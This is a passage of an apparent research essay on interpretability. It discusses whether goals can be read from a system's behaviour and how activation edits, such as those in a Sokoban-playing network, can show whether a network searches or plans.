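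Goals are at least as hard to identify from behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a measure that counts a system as goal-directed to the extent one can predict its behavior by assuming it optimizes some utility function. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for obtaining cheese, so random wandering fits that goal as well as any other behavior.

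Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property. They argue that examining a network's internals does not solve the problem of distinguishing a goal from a more detailed version of it. This is a good reason to be careful about naming a network's goal. It matters less for whether the network searches, because the effect of a particular edit on a particular choice does not depend on what anyone calls the goal.

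Suppose the search program and its table give the same answer for every maze. If someone edits the program's working copy of the map to turn an open square on the best route into a wall, the program will take the next best route. The table has no working copy of the map or intermediate steps to edit, and changing one of its rows changes only one answer. A network made by unrolling the program's loop would respond to the map edit as the program does. Interventions can therefore distinguish systems that behave identically, and by this test the unrolled network belongs with the search program.

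Editing a network's activations is a reliable test of whether it uses a plan only if the edits target the channels that carry the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues directly changed the Sokoban network's player-movement channels, the player made the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on probes. They attribute the difference to the probes also relying on channels that were only correlated with the plan. An experimenter using only the probes would have underestimated how much the plan affects the player's moves.

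Facts inside a network may also be too entangled to change one at a time. NicholasKees and janus ask whether anyone could make a network believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without ruining its arithmetic. They add that experiments often test something narrower than the hypothesis researchers care about. For example, if linear probes find no candidate routes, the network could still be searching by comparing gaps in the walls.
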